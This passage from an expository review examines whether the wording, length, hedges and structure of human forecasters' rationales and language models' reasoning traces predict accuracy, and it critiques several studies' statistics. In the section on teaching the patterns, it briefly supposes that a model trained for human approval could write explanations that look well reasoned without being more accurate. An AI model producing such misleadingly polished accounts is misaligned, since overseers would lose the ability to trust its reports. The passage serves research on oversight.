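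The marks also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o normally marked all 60 patterns together. When the researchers had it mark them one at a time on a sample of 500 rationales, only 60% of the marks stayed the same, and it found clear evidence of Forecast and Rationale Misalign in 497 of the 500. GPT-4o apparently marks each pattern more selectively when it sees the contrasting patterns in the same prompt. Anyone who uses one pattern from the list alone is therefore using a different measure that hasn't been tested.

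### How much the score predicts

For comparison, the study built a second score the same way from 122 older text measures, including word-category counts and the comparison-class and complexity measures from the earlier work. These are the correlations with accuracy and their squares, which give the share of variation in accuracy that a straight-line prediction explains.

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
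|---|---|---|
| Reasoning patterns | .19 (about 4%) | .51 (about 26%) |
| Older text measures | .06 (about 0.4%) | .39 (about 15%) |

To interpret these figures roughly, suppose that score and accuracy both followed bell curves. The higher reasoning score would then identify the more accurate of two forecasts about 56% of the time, and the more accurate of two forecasters about 67% of the time. The judge model has clearly improved on word counts, but an overseer who trusted one forecast over another because of its score would still be wrong nearly half the time.

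The correlation between length and accuracy was .24 for forecasters but below .01 for single forecasts, so length can't explain the result for single forecasts. The choice of judge model mattered a little. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the figures were .15 for single forecasts and .54 for forecasters. Using a more flexible statistical method than LASSO raised the figure for single forecasts from .19 to .22.

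The judge model's input included the forecaster's probability as well as the text, and the pattern with the largest weight compares the two directly. A judge model might also rate the reasoning lower because 60% is a strange forecast for an unlikely event, regardless of the rationale. An overseer usually has both the answer and the reasoning, so using both is legitimate. But the .19 measures the value of a forecast and its rationale together, so finding the text's contribution would require a baseline that uses the probability alone.

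### Weak forecasts stand out

A correlation assumes that accuracy rises by the same amount with each step up in score. To test this, Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal bins by score. Accuracy averaged −0.13 in the lowest bin and −0.04 in the third, and changed little after that. The table shows how much accuracy rose from the first to the last bin in each group of three.

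| | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (Brier score against the crowd) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Forecasters (standardized accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

For individual forecasts, the score is mostly useful for identifying a group that is much worse than the rest. It barely separates good forecasts from excellent ones. For forecasters, the score is also useful higher up the scale, though the largest differences are still at the bottom.

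This makes sense if bad reasoning has more visible signs than accuracy does. Readers have reason to doubt a forecast if its rationale rests on a hunch, leaves out contrary evidence or contradicts the stated probability. Among rationales without such faults, accuracy depends mostly on luck and knowledge, and a short text may show little of either.

Even forecasts that pass the filter tend to be less accurate than the crowd's. The average over all forecasts was about −0.045, and the figures for the lowest bins imply that forecasts in the upper two-thirds averaged roughly 0.02 to 0.03 worse than the crowd. If a crowd forecast is available, a decent rationale is therefore only a weak reason to prefer an individual's forecast.

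### Compared with a track record

The figure of .19 could be small because the score is poor or because single events are hard to predict. To find out which, Karvetski and colleagues compared the score with other indicators of skill. They fitted the weights in one season and tested them in the next, on 990 combinations of forecaster and season. The table gives average correlations over three pairs of seasons.

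| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | .16 | .55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | .13 | .57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .09 | .52 |
| Older text measures | .05 | .43 |
| Word count | .03 | .30 |

The reasoning score predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than a whole season's track record did, even though it needs only one rationale. This suggests that much of the score's weakness comes from luck in any single event. A track record is clearly better for judging forecasters.

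Some of the .55 may reflect how active forecasters were rather than how they reasoned. The model behind it used the number of questions each person had answered as well as their reasoning patterns, and its target was each forecaster's accuracy multiplied by the share of questions they attempted.

The signal in a rationale seems to come partly from who is writing (source level) and partly from the specific forecast (item level). A forecaster's average reasoning profile predicted the accuracy of that person's individual forecasts with a correlation of .11, while the score for the particular rationale reached .16. The two scores used different weights, so the gap is only suggestive. A cleaner test would compare each forecaster's better rationales with their worse ones.

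### New questions and new forecasters

GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and may have included the outcomes of the ACE questions, which covered events in 2011–2015, so GPT-4o could have marked down reasoning that led to a wrong forecast. The test for forecasters had a smaller weakness. It split the data by combination of person and season, so the same person could supply data both for fitting the weights and for testing them.

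A second dataset, from an experiment with different forecasters, largely removes both problems. Its 24 questions resolved in summer 2025, well after the model's training data ended. The forecasters gave ranges for quantities instead of probabilities, so the researchers reworded five of the pattern descriptions but kept the weights from ACE. They ranked accuracy within each question.

The correlations were .16 over 42,809 rationales and .46 over 2,221 forecasters. These are close to the original .19 and .51, so memorized outcomes can't account for much of the result. Human readers' ratings did slightly better here than the score did on single forecasts, though they had done much worse in ACE. The score again worked best at the bottom of the range.

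This is the strongest evidence in the study. The reasoning score still predicted accuracy for new questions, new people and a new kind of forecast without refitting, so it probably captures something general about how people explain forecasts.

### Teaching the patterns

None of this shows that adopting the patterns makes anyone more accurate. ACE offers a partial test, because the organizers randomly assigned some forecasters to probability training, which taught them to use comparison classes, average several estimates and avoid common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had the training with 199 who had none.

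Trained forecasters wrote 42.5 words on average, against 29.0 for the untrained group. Even after an adjustment for length, they scored higher on five patterns: statistical reasoning, combining statistics with causes, recommended forecasting practices, relying on facts, and using easily found news or data. But the two groups were almost equally accurate (−0.12 for trained forecasters and −0.13 for untrained ones on the standardized scale).

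The groups were too small to rule out an improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation. In their earlier and larger analysis of the same tournament, Karvetski and colleagues did find that trained forecasters were slightly more accurate. So the training may have helped by an amount too small to detect in this sample.

Of the five patterns that changed, only statistical reasoning counts toward the final score, and its weight is tiny. The course mostly taught habits that don't count toward the score, so the course's failure to raise accuracy isn't strong evidence against the score. The result does show that people can learn to show more signs of good reasoning in their writing while becoming little or no more accurate. A model trained to write explanations that people approve of could do the same on a much larger scale.

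Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that their main findings are correlations. They also point out that a rationale can leave out knowledge that is hard to put into words, or give a justification the forecaster made up afterwards. All their evidence comes from forecasting, and they leave open whether the method would work elsewhere.

### Forecasts written by models

All the rationales so far came from people. The evidence on whether the same signal exists in language models' forecasts is much weaker.

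Models forecast well enough to make the question worthwhile. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Prophet Arena from events that people bet on at Kalshi, a prediction market. They gave 23 models and model variants the same news and market prices, and collected a probability and a short rationale for each possible outcome. On 1,367 events that resolved by October 2025, the best model, GPT-5, had an average Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market prices (lower is better). The difference was within the margin of error, and the models had seen those prices.

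AI forecasters have improved since then. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 20 points per question in spring 2025. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reported that the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026.

Yang and colleagues also assessed the models' reasoning. They asked each model to explain in more detail its forecasts for a sample of 100 events, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 score the explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The criteria were the choice of sources, the evidence taken from them, how well the model combined that evidence, how well the probability followed from the reasoning, and the treatment of uncertainty. Here are the five models they highlight.

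| | Average reasoning mark | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The models with the best and worst marks for reasoning also had the best and worst forecasts, respectively. The two rankings differed among the models in between. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second for reasoning but fourth for accuracy.

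The paper gives a reasoning mark and a Brier score for each of eleven models, and the correlation between the two is −0.87 (negative because lower Brier scores are better). Three weak models account for a lot of this. Among the other eight the correlation is −0.61, which could easily be luck with so few models, especially as three of the eight are versions of GPT-5. As with human forecasters, the clearest result is that models with poor reasoning marks forecast poorly.

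These comparisons all use averages, so they don't show whether GPT-5's better-explained forecasts are more accurate than its worse-explained ones, which is what an overseer using GPT-5 would want to know. Yang and colleagues attribute the other models' less accurate predictions to weaker synthesis of evidence and a poorer fit between reasoning and probability. They may be right, but a stronger model could also be better at both forecasting and writing explanations without one causing the other.

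In their own results, the prompt that asked for detailed reasoning barely changed the forecasts. Every model's average Brier score rose or fell by less than 0.02, and they conclude that the prompt mainly produced a structured summary. The marks may therefore reflect how well a model writes up a forecast it would have made anyway.

### Why polish could weaken the signal

There is another reason to expect a weaker signal from models, though it is an inference from the human results that neither study tested.

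The human score predicts accuracy mainly by identifying bad rationales, such as hunches, sweeping claims and arguments that contradict the forecaster's own number. Current language models rarely write rationales like these. Their explanations usually cite evidence, mention the other side and end with a measured conclusion, whether or not the forecast is good. If nearly all of them would score in the upper two-thirds of the human range, there would be few bad rationales to filter out.

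A standard formula gives an idea of the size of the loss. If a score has a correlation of r with accuracy in one group, and varies only u times as much in another group, the correlation in the second group should be

> r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

provided that the underlying relationship is the same straight line. If model rationales varied half as much as human ones (u = 0.5), a correlation of .19 would fall to about .10, and .51 would fall to about .28. The real loss could be greater, because the relationship is flatter in the upper part of the range, where most of the model rationales would be.

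Among human forecasters, the quality of a rationale helps predict accuracy partly because careless forecasters write careless rationales. An overseer with many answers from one model would also lose that part of the signal.

Some evidence suggests that the link between reasoning and accuracy isn't only due to polish. Zong and colleagues studied financial analysts who all wrote in a professional style, and the text still gave some indication of which of an analyst's forecasts were better, although differences in difficulty may explain part of this. The human score gives the most weight to whether the reasons fit the probability, which has little to do with polish. For example, a well-written argument that an event is unlikely doesn't fit a forecast of 70%.

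The Prophet Arena marks suggest something similar. Among the four stronger models in the table, average marks ranged only from 3.40 to 3.69 for the choice of sources, but from 2.93 to 4.14 for combining the evidence. A score designed for models might work better if it were based on how the evidence leads to the probability, and not on signs of diligence that every model displays.

Prophet Arena records much of the data needed for a direct test, because many models give a probability and a rationale for the same events. Researchers could subtract each model's average reasoning score and average Brier score from its individual results, then check whether the better-explained forecasts on each event were more accurate. This would control for both the question and the forecaster, which none of the human studies did.

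## Scoring the wording and length of model reasoning

The least compute-intensive reasoning scores count things in the text, such as hedges, causal words or total words. A short program can do this for millions of answers without a judge model or access to the answering model's internals.

Each of these features has a plausible link to error. Language models learned to write from people, who hedge when they are unsure, so a model may hedge when it has no clearly favored answer. Causal words such as "because" may indicate that the text ties its conclusion to evidence. Talk about one's own thinking ("wait, let me check") often comes just after something has gone wrong. A trace may run long because the model has tried several approaches without success. But hard questions could also produce most of these features.

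### Most wrong answers contain no hedge

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out who or what the question was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered nearly everything else. They wrote short answers with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so their hedges are in the answers rather than in a reasoning trace.

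The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Question difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, because the odds of a hedge were still about 2.5 times as high for wrong answers after adjusting for differences between questions and between models.

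An overseer who checked the 200 hedged answers would find 128 errors, compared with about 89 in 200 answers picked at random. They would miss the other 390 errors (75.3% of the total).

For a yes-or-no signal like this, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the hedging rates for wrong and right answers, or 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2 = 0.57. (Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 for a version with three levels of certainty.) Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, the AUROC would have been only 0.62, because three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedging either.

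A model has to guess which chief is meant when it answers an incomplete question such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" But hedges appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it.

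Hedges are also hard to define. The two raters' agreement was initially 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they had to reread the definitions and score the hedges again. Their "not hedged" group includes answers with words such as "likely", so a different definition would give different rates.

### Hedges that follow a calculated confidence

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) made a model's hedges much more informative by telling it how much certainty to express. Their system first prompts the model six times for information relevant to a question. A small trained network estimates how likely each of the resulting statements is to be true, partly from how often the model repeated it. The model then writes its answer using phrases that match those estimates, such as "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure but possibly".

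| | Qwen3.5-35B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, most certain wording | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| Right, middle level | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| Right, least certain wording | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| Answers with no such wording | 67% | 29% |

In both models, accuracy falls steadily as the stated level of certainty falls. But Qwen used no certainty wording in 67% of its answers, and 58.7% of those were right, so an overseer would learn little from the wording about most of its answers. Llama's wording was about as informative and covered more than twice as many answers. Reports of a hedge-based score should therefore give both the accuracy at each level and the share of answers that have a level.

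These hedges work because a separate calculation supplied the confidence. When models choose their own hedges, the same phrase can mean different things on different tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, told 13 models to hedge when uncertain and tested them on 11 datasets. For each sentence a model wrote, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence. To find the confidence that goes with a hedge such as "I think", they averaged these shares over all the sentences containing it, separately for each model and dataset.

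They then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 when the new sentences came from the same dataset and 0.26 when they came from a different one. The error was larger across datasets for all 13 models.

The order of the hedges, from most to least confident, seemed more stable largely because it included unhedged sentences as a category. Without them, the average correlation between the orderings on different datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So it seems safer to score whether a sentence contains a hedge than to give "probably" and "possibly" fixed values. But Liu and Cohan measured whether a model's answers agreed with each other, not whether they were correct.

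### Hedges in long traces

Nearly every trace of several thousand words contains a hedge, so a score has to use how often hedges occur. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) measured the hedging rate, which is the share of sentences with at least one hedge, for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered competition-style mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and very hard questions in many subjects from Humanity's Last Exam.

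| | Omni-MATH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | about 70% | about 9% |
| Median hedging rate | about 10% | about 20% |
| Hedging and accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Hedging and accuracy, Claude | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Accuracy per extra 1,000 words, DeepSeek-R1 | −6.2 points | no pattern |
| Accuracy per extra 1,000 words, Claude | −3 points | no pattern |
| Five-word rule | 0.305 | 0.215 |
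| Model's stated confidence | 0.065 | 0.085 |

The correlations between hedging and correctness are small. The largest, −0.24, accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether answers are right, and the smallest could be due to chance. Yet the typical hedging rate was twice as high on the harder benchmark as on the easier one. The hedging rate apparently distinguished the harder benchmark from the easier one better than it distinguished right answers from wrong ones within the harder benchmark.

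The last two rows are Matthews correlations, which measure how well a yes-or-no prediction matches whether the answer was right (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The five-word rule predicts that an answer is wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most strongly linked to errors, including "guess" and "stuck". It did much better than a cut-off on the confidence the models stated when asked. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy when it used "guess" was 42% of its usual accuracy, while Claude's was 80%.

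This is a good result for a rule that anyone could apply with a text search, but it probably overstates how well the rule works. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose the words for their association with errors on both benchmarks, apparently using the same traces they later used for testing. Even when they trained a classifier on one benchmark and tested it on the other, they used words chosen with data from both.

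The longer list of 25 words also includes "positions", "constraints" and "four", which seem more likely to come from problems about arrangements than from doubt. DeepSeek-R1 got 58% of the discrete mathematics problems right and 78% of the algebra problems, so words that indicate the topic would help predict errors.

The third problem is that a longer trace has more chances to contain any given word. A word that appears on average once every 2,000 words has a 39% chance of appearing in a trace of 1,000 words and a 99% chance in one of 10,000. On Omni-MATH, where longer traces were less accurate, the rule must partly measure length. Length can't explain the rule's result on Humanity's Last Exam, where it had no clear link to accuracy.

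Hardly any words predicted a right answer. Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy for both models on both benchmarks, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues attributed that to chance. Bad reasoning seems to leave more visible signs than good reasoning, as it does with human forecasters.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, offer better evidence that hedges reflect more than a question's difficulty. They collected 100 responses to each question from reasoning models and compared right and wrong responses to the same question. They also divided the number of hedges by the length of the response, so that long responses wouldn't score higher just for having more words. In the two models they examined this way, wrong responses still had more hedges per word, and more words such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively".

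"However" was a good sign in the human forecasts, where it suggested the writer had weighed both sides. In a model's trace, it may more often mean the model has just dropped an approach, so a word list built from human writing can't be applied to traces unchanged.

### A classifier trained on rationales

A classifier can be given every word in a rationale and learn which ones are useful for prediction, so researchers don't have to choose them in advance. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) used this approach on 30,300 labels that four models had given to things teachers said in mathematics lessons. The labels describe teaching moves, such as restating a student's words or pressing a student for reasoning. Each label came with a short rationale, and its correctness was judged against labels from human experts. The classifier received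 only the rationale, as a list of words with unusual ones weighted more heavily, and predicted whether the label was right.

Its F1 was 0.83. F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the labels the classifier accepted that were actually right (0.807), and recall is the share of the right labels that it accepted (0.854). The formula is

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

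which gives 2 × 0.807 × 0.854 / 1.661 = 0.83.

Unlike an AUROC of 0.5, an F1 of 0.5 isn't equivalent to guessing. The study's figures imply that about 54% of the labels were right, so a classifier that accepted every label would have a precision of 0.54, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.70. The study's classifier improved on that, with an F1 of 0.83. It rejected about 76% of the wrong labels and 15% of the right ones, but these figures don't show what it learned.

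The classifier may have learned which labels are error-prone. A rationale nearly always reveals its label, because a model that chose "restating" will write that the teacher repeats the student's words. Suppose half the labels are of a kind that is right 90% of the time, and the other half are of a kind that is right 20% of the time. A classifier that accepted all of the first kind and rejected all of the second would have an F1 of 0.86 without assessing the quality of the reasoning.

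The results for separate labels suggest that this happened to some extent. Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each label, which can't gain anything from recognizing the label. F1 was 0.86 for pressing for accuracy and 0.78 for restating, but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning and 0.46 for getting students to relate to each other's ideas. The general classifier scored only 0.15 on that last label, and it may have learned to reject nearly every label of that kind. F1 also depends on how many labels of each kind are right, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. A simple table of each model's accuracy on each label would have been a more useful baseline than the other word-based classifiers in the study.

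Their train-test split raises a second doubt. They put a random 80% of the labels in the training set and 20% in the test set, balancing only the share of right labels. But the four models had labeled the same lessons, and there were nearly three labels for each of the 10,522 teacher utterances. If one of an utterance's three labels is in the test set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. Rationales often quote or paraphrase the lesson, so the classifier could recognize an utterance by its unusual words and predict that a second model had made the same mistake as the first. Kirin found the same kind of leak, and keeping all of a lesson's labels on one side of the split would prevent it here.

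Their analysis of word categories is easier to interpret. Rationales for wrong labels contained more tentative words and more words about thinking, such as "think" and "realize". Rationales for right labels contained more causal words, but these were very rare, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12 for wrong labels. At the higher rate, about one in 25 rationales of 22 words would contain a causal word. Contrast words such as "but" and "however" showed no significant difference.

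Word counts also can't show whose doubt a hedge expresses. In one wrong rationale that the study gives as an example of hedging, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the teacher was clarifying "the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". The word "might" concerns the measurement, and the sentence expresses no doubt about the label.

Wang and colleagues' classifiers, which used counts of hedges and similar words, had F1 scores of 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for another. If right answers were the positive class, always predicting "right" would get the same scores for models that were right 60% and 76% of the time. Without knowing how often each model was right, we can learn little from the F1 scores about how useful the words are.

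### Words that go with confidence but not accuracy

Some wording may reflect a model's confidence but not its accuracy. To separate the two, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues had nine models reason about 21,500 multiple-choice questions (*Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, 2026). They added "So, the answer is" to the end of each trace and measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option. They used LASSO, the method that produced the human forecasting score, to find words and phrases that predicted confidence, and a similar regression to find those that predicted accuracy.

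The two lists overlapped little. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, "wait" and "looking" went with higher confidence but had no weight in predicting accuracy. In Nvidia's Nemotron, "perhaps" and "alternatively" went with both lower confidence and lower accuracy. As with the human forecasting score, though, a low or zero weight doesn't show that a word is useless. For two of the models, all the listed words had zero weight in the accuracy regression, including "stuck", which Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had linked to errors.

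The weights also differed between models. The word "correct" was associated with higher confidence in Nemotron and lower confidence in Microsoft's Phi-4. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Oops, Wait* that words such as "wait" and "therefore" were strongly correlated with correctness, but that the pattern depended on how a model had been trained and changed little with its size. A word list fitted to one model may therefore work for a larger version trained the same way, but fail for a model trained differently, even one of the same size.

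Ozaki and colleagues then tested whether the words cause overconfidence. They told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and calibration improved in seven of the nine models. Several models performed worse, however, which contradicts their conclusion that this works without a loss of performance. The Llama model's expected calibration error fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 25%, which is close to guessing on questions with four or five options. Phi-4's accuracy fell by 6 points, although Qwen3's rose by 7.

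Results from the opposite instruction cast more doubt on the causal claim. When the researchers told the models to *use* the phrases, which should have worsened overconfidence if the phrases caused it, calibration improved in five of the nine models. Perhaps any unusual instruction about wording changes how these models reason. An overseer can still use the phrases as a signal, but banning them is unlikely to make a model's confidence more trustworthy and would remove whatever information they carried.

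### When shorter is better

The findings on length seem to conflict because the comparisons hold different things fixed. Better human forecasters wrote longer rationales, but length barely predicted which individual forecasts were accurate. It probably reflected how much effort a person usually made. Models write long text whether or not the task requires it, so differences in length are more likely to reflect the question.

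Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compared traces on different questions. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was about 19 points lower when its trace was 3,000 words longer. But DeepSeek-R1 got 82% of the easiest group of problems right and 67% of the hardest, and harder problems usually need more reasoning, so difficulty probably explains at least part of the 19-point difference.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the relationship disappeared. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues suggest that length helps predict correctness only on questions within a model's abilities, where a long trace signals unusual difficulty. If nearly every question is too hard, a short trace may just mean that the model stopped early or guessed. The exam's mix of subjects could also hide a relationship, since a proof takes more text than a historical fact.

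The link between length and accuracy also varies by model. Claude generally wrote longer traces than DeepSeek-R1, and Claude's accuracy fell only half as fast with each extra 1,000 words, so a cut-off fitted to DeepSeek-R1 would flag too many of Claude's traces. When Wang and colleagues compared responses from the same model to the same question, shorter responses were still more often right in reasoning models, but there was no stable pattern in models without reasoning training.

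The appropriate length for a rationale depends on what it has to explain. For most label types in the classroom study, correct labels had shorter rationales than incorrect ones. The exception was the label for getting students to relate to each other's ideas, where rationales for correct labels were longer, with a median of about 22 words. To justify that label, a model has to describe what the teacher said and how it connected two students, and a shorter rationale may have left out one of the three people.

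## Scoring the structure of a trace and the behaviours in it

Counting how often a model writes "wait" doesn't distinguish a correction that fixes the answer from one more in a series of failed attempts. To tell these apart, researchers have tried to score how the steps of a trace fit together, or what the model does in each step, such as planning or checking. A word search can't find most of this, so these scores usually need a second language model to read and label the trace.

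### Counting abandoned steps

Feng and colleagues turned each trace into a graph, meaning a diagram of steps joined by arrows. They gave the trace to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for the diagram in Graphviz, a plain-text language for drawing graphs. Each distinct step became a node, and an arrow ran from one step to another if the later step used information from the earlier one. When the model gave up on an approach, its next attempt had to branch off from the step where the two paths divided, not from the dead end. Claude marked successful steps in blue and failed attempts in pink, and a program counted them:

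> Failed-Step Fraction = number of failed steps / number of all steps

Suppose a model restates a problem, spends four steps on a factorization that leads nowhere, then goes back and solves it by substitution. If the graph has 16 steps and only those 4 are pink, the fraction of pink steps is 4/16, or 0.25.

A step counts as failed if the model abandons it, whether or not the step is false. If a model makes a mistake in its second step and continues to a wrong answer without abandoning anything, the fraction is 0. The fraction is higher if the model tries a bad approach, drops it and gets the right answer. The measure therefore can't detect a mistake unless the model abandons the step that contains it.

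The ten models in the study answered 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions, 16 times each. After Feng and colleagues removed each question's averages, lower fractions were associated with right answers in all ten models and both subjects. Shorter traces and less reviewing were also associated with right answers in most models, but less consistently.

In mathematics, the associations were clearest on the three hardest of six difficulty levels. Feng and colleagues suggest that models can solve easy problems in many ways, so the reasoning path matters less. Easy problems also produce fewer wrong answers to compare with right ones.

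Other features of the graphs, such as how often the reasoning branched and how many steps had nothing leading into them, were weaker predictors and mostly worked only in mathematics. How early the first failed step came made little or no difference.

The labels need more checking. A judge model agreed with human labels about 90% of the time on the split between reviewing and making progress. For the graphs, the reported check is that all of Claude's Graphviz code ran without errors, which shows that the diagrams were well formed but not that a person would have marked the same steps as failed.

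### Choosing among 64 traces

Feng and colleagues then had each model attempt every problem 64 times and kept the answer from the trace with the lowest fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this was roughly 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than picking a trace at random, though their introduction gives the gain as up to 10%. The method also improved every model's accuracy on the science questions.

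One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the gains amount to about two to four problems. The error bars come from resampling the 64 traces while keeping the same 30 problems, so they don't measure how much the gains would vary on another year's competition.

This is evidence that the feature predicts right answers, though Feng and colleagues call it evidence that the feature causes them. They selected among traces without changing any of them, so a feature that merely accompanies right answers would have done just as well. The highlighting system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which marks random punctuation whenever it is wrong, would pass the same test perfectly.

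An overseer wants to predict which answers are right, though, and this is a good test of that because it compares answers to the same question and the fraction has no weights to fit. Claude 3.7 also did the labeling without the true answers, and it was the weakest at mathematics of the models in this test, so it probably wasn't just solving the problems itself.

Feng and colleagues compared the fraction only with random choice, the shortest trace and the trace with the least reviewing (or the most, for Claude). They left out an important comparison, majority vote, which takes the most common of the 64 answers to a question and doesn't need a second model to read 64 long traces. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that the graphs add any information beyond agreement among the answers.

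Picking the most extreme trace can also sharply reduce accuracy. On another set of 180 competition problems, choosing Qwen's shortest trace, or the one with the least reviewing, reduced its accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training. Whatever the reason, a feature that predicts accuracy across ordinary traces may fail on the most extreme of 64.

### Deleting abandoned branches

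In their other experiment, Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B and cut each one off right after an abandoned branch. They then had the model continue from that point eight times, with the branch left in, deleted, or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

| | Branch left in | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
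|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

This is much better evidence of cause, because the problem and the earlier steps stayed the same while the text of the branch changed. Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The models had already rejected these approaches, but the text apparently still influenced what they wrote next.

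The result is hard to generalize because all 240 traces had ended in a wrong answer. Text from such a trace is more likely than usual to contain whatever caused the error, so deleting almost any part of it might help. The experiment didn't delete successful steps of the same length, which would have been a fair comparison. It also didn't delete branches from traces that ended with the right answer, where a failed attempt may have helped by ruling something out.

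An overseer can use the Failed-Step Fraction to predict wrong answers even if abandoned branches are only a symptom of the model's difficulty. Whether those branches cause wrong answers matters more to a developer who hopes to improve a model by pruning its traces.

### Behaviours that became more common

Developers train reasoning models to write long traces before answering. These traces look careful because they include checks, alternatives and expressions of confusion. Nyandwi and colleagues asked whether the behaviours that became more common in such models are also associated with right answers.

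They collected 15,282 traces from 15 fairly small open-weight models on six benchmarks, three of which included images. GPT-4o marked nine behaviours as present or absent in each trace. For each behaviour *b*, they calculated

> Behavioral Lift(*b*) = P(right | *b* present) − P(right | *b* absent)

where P(right | *b* present) is the share of answers that were right among traces showing the behaviour. If 70% of the answers are right when a model makes a plan and 60% when it doesn't, planning has a Lift of +10 points.

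Here are six of the nine behaviours. The middle columns show how often each one appeared on a set of mathematics problems, and the Lift column covers all 8,282 text-only traces.

| Behaviour | What the judge model looks for | Reasoning models | Other models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | The right facts or methods for the subject | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 |
| Confidence calibration | Certainty that matches the strength of the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 |
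| Self-awareness | Noticing what the given information can't settle | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 |
| Self-correction | Revising an earlier step | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 |
| Hypothesis testing | Considering and checking alternatives | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | Expressing doubt or confusion | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 |

Self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressed doubt were three to five times as common in the reasoning models, but they had the lowest Lifts of all nine behaviours. Doubt appeared in 30.8% of wrong traces and 20.1% of right ones. Using doubt to predict errors gives an AUROC of about 0.55, similar to the result for hedges in the short factual answers that Sadi and colleagues studied.

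Self-correction has a low Lift partly because it is evidence both that something went wrong and that the model may have fixed it. Among traces in which GPT-4o found at least one failure, those with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those without. A later revision is therefore a good sign when an overseer has already found a mistake in a trace, but the word "actually" in an otherwise clean trace is weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

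### Confidence calibration and the true answer

The most striking result is for confidence calibration. Answers were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o marked it present and 20.0% of the time when GPT-4o marked it absent. As a yes-or-no predictor of correctness, this label would have an AUROC of 0.92. But GPT-4o was given the true answer, which is the first kind of leak described earlier. The same prompt also asked whether the trace reached the correct conclusion, so GPT-4o judged correctness and calibration in a single pass.

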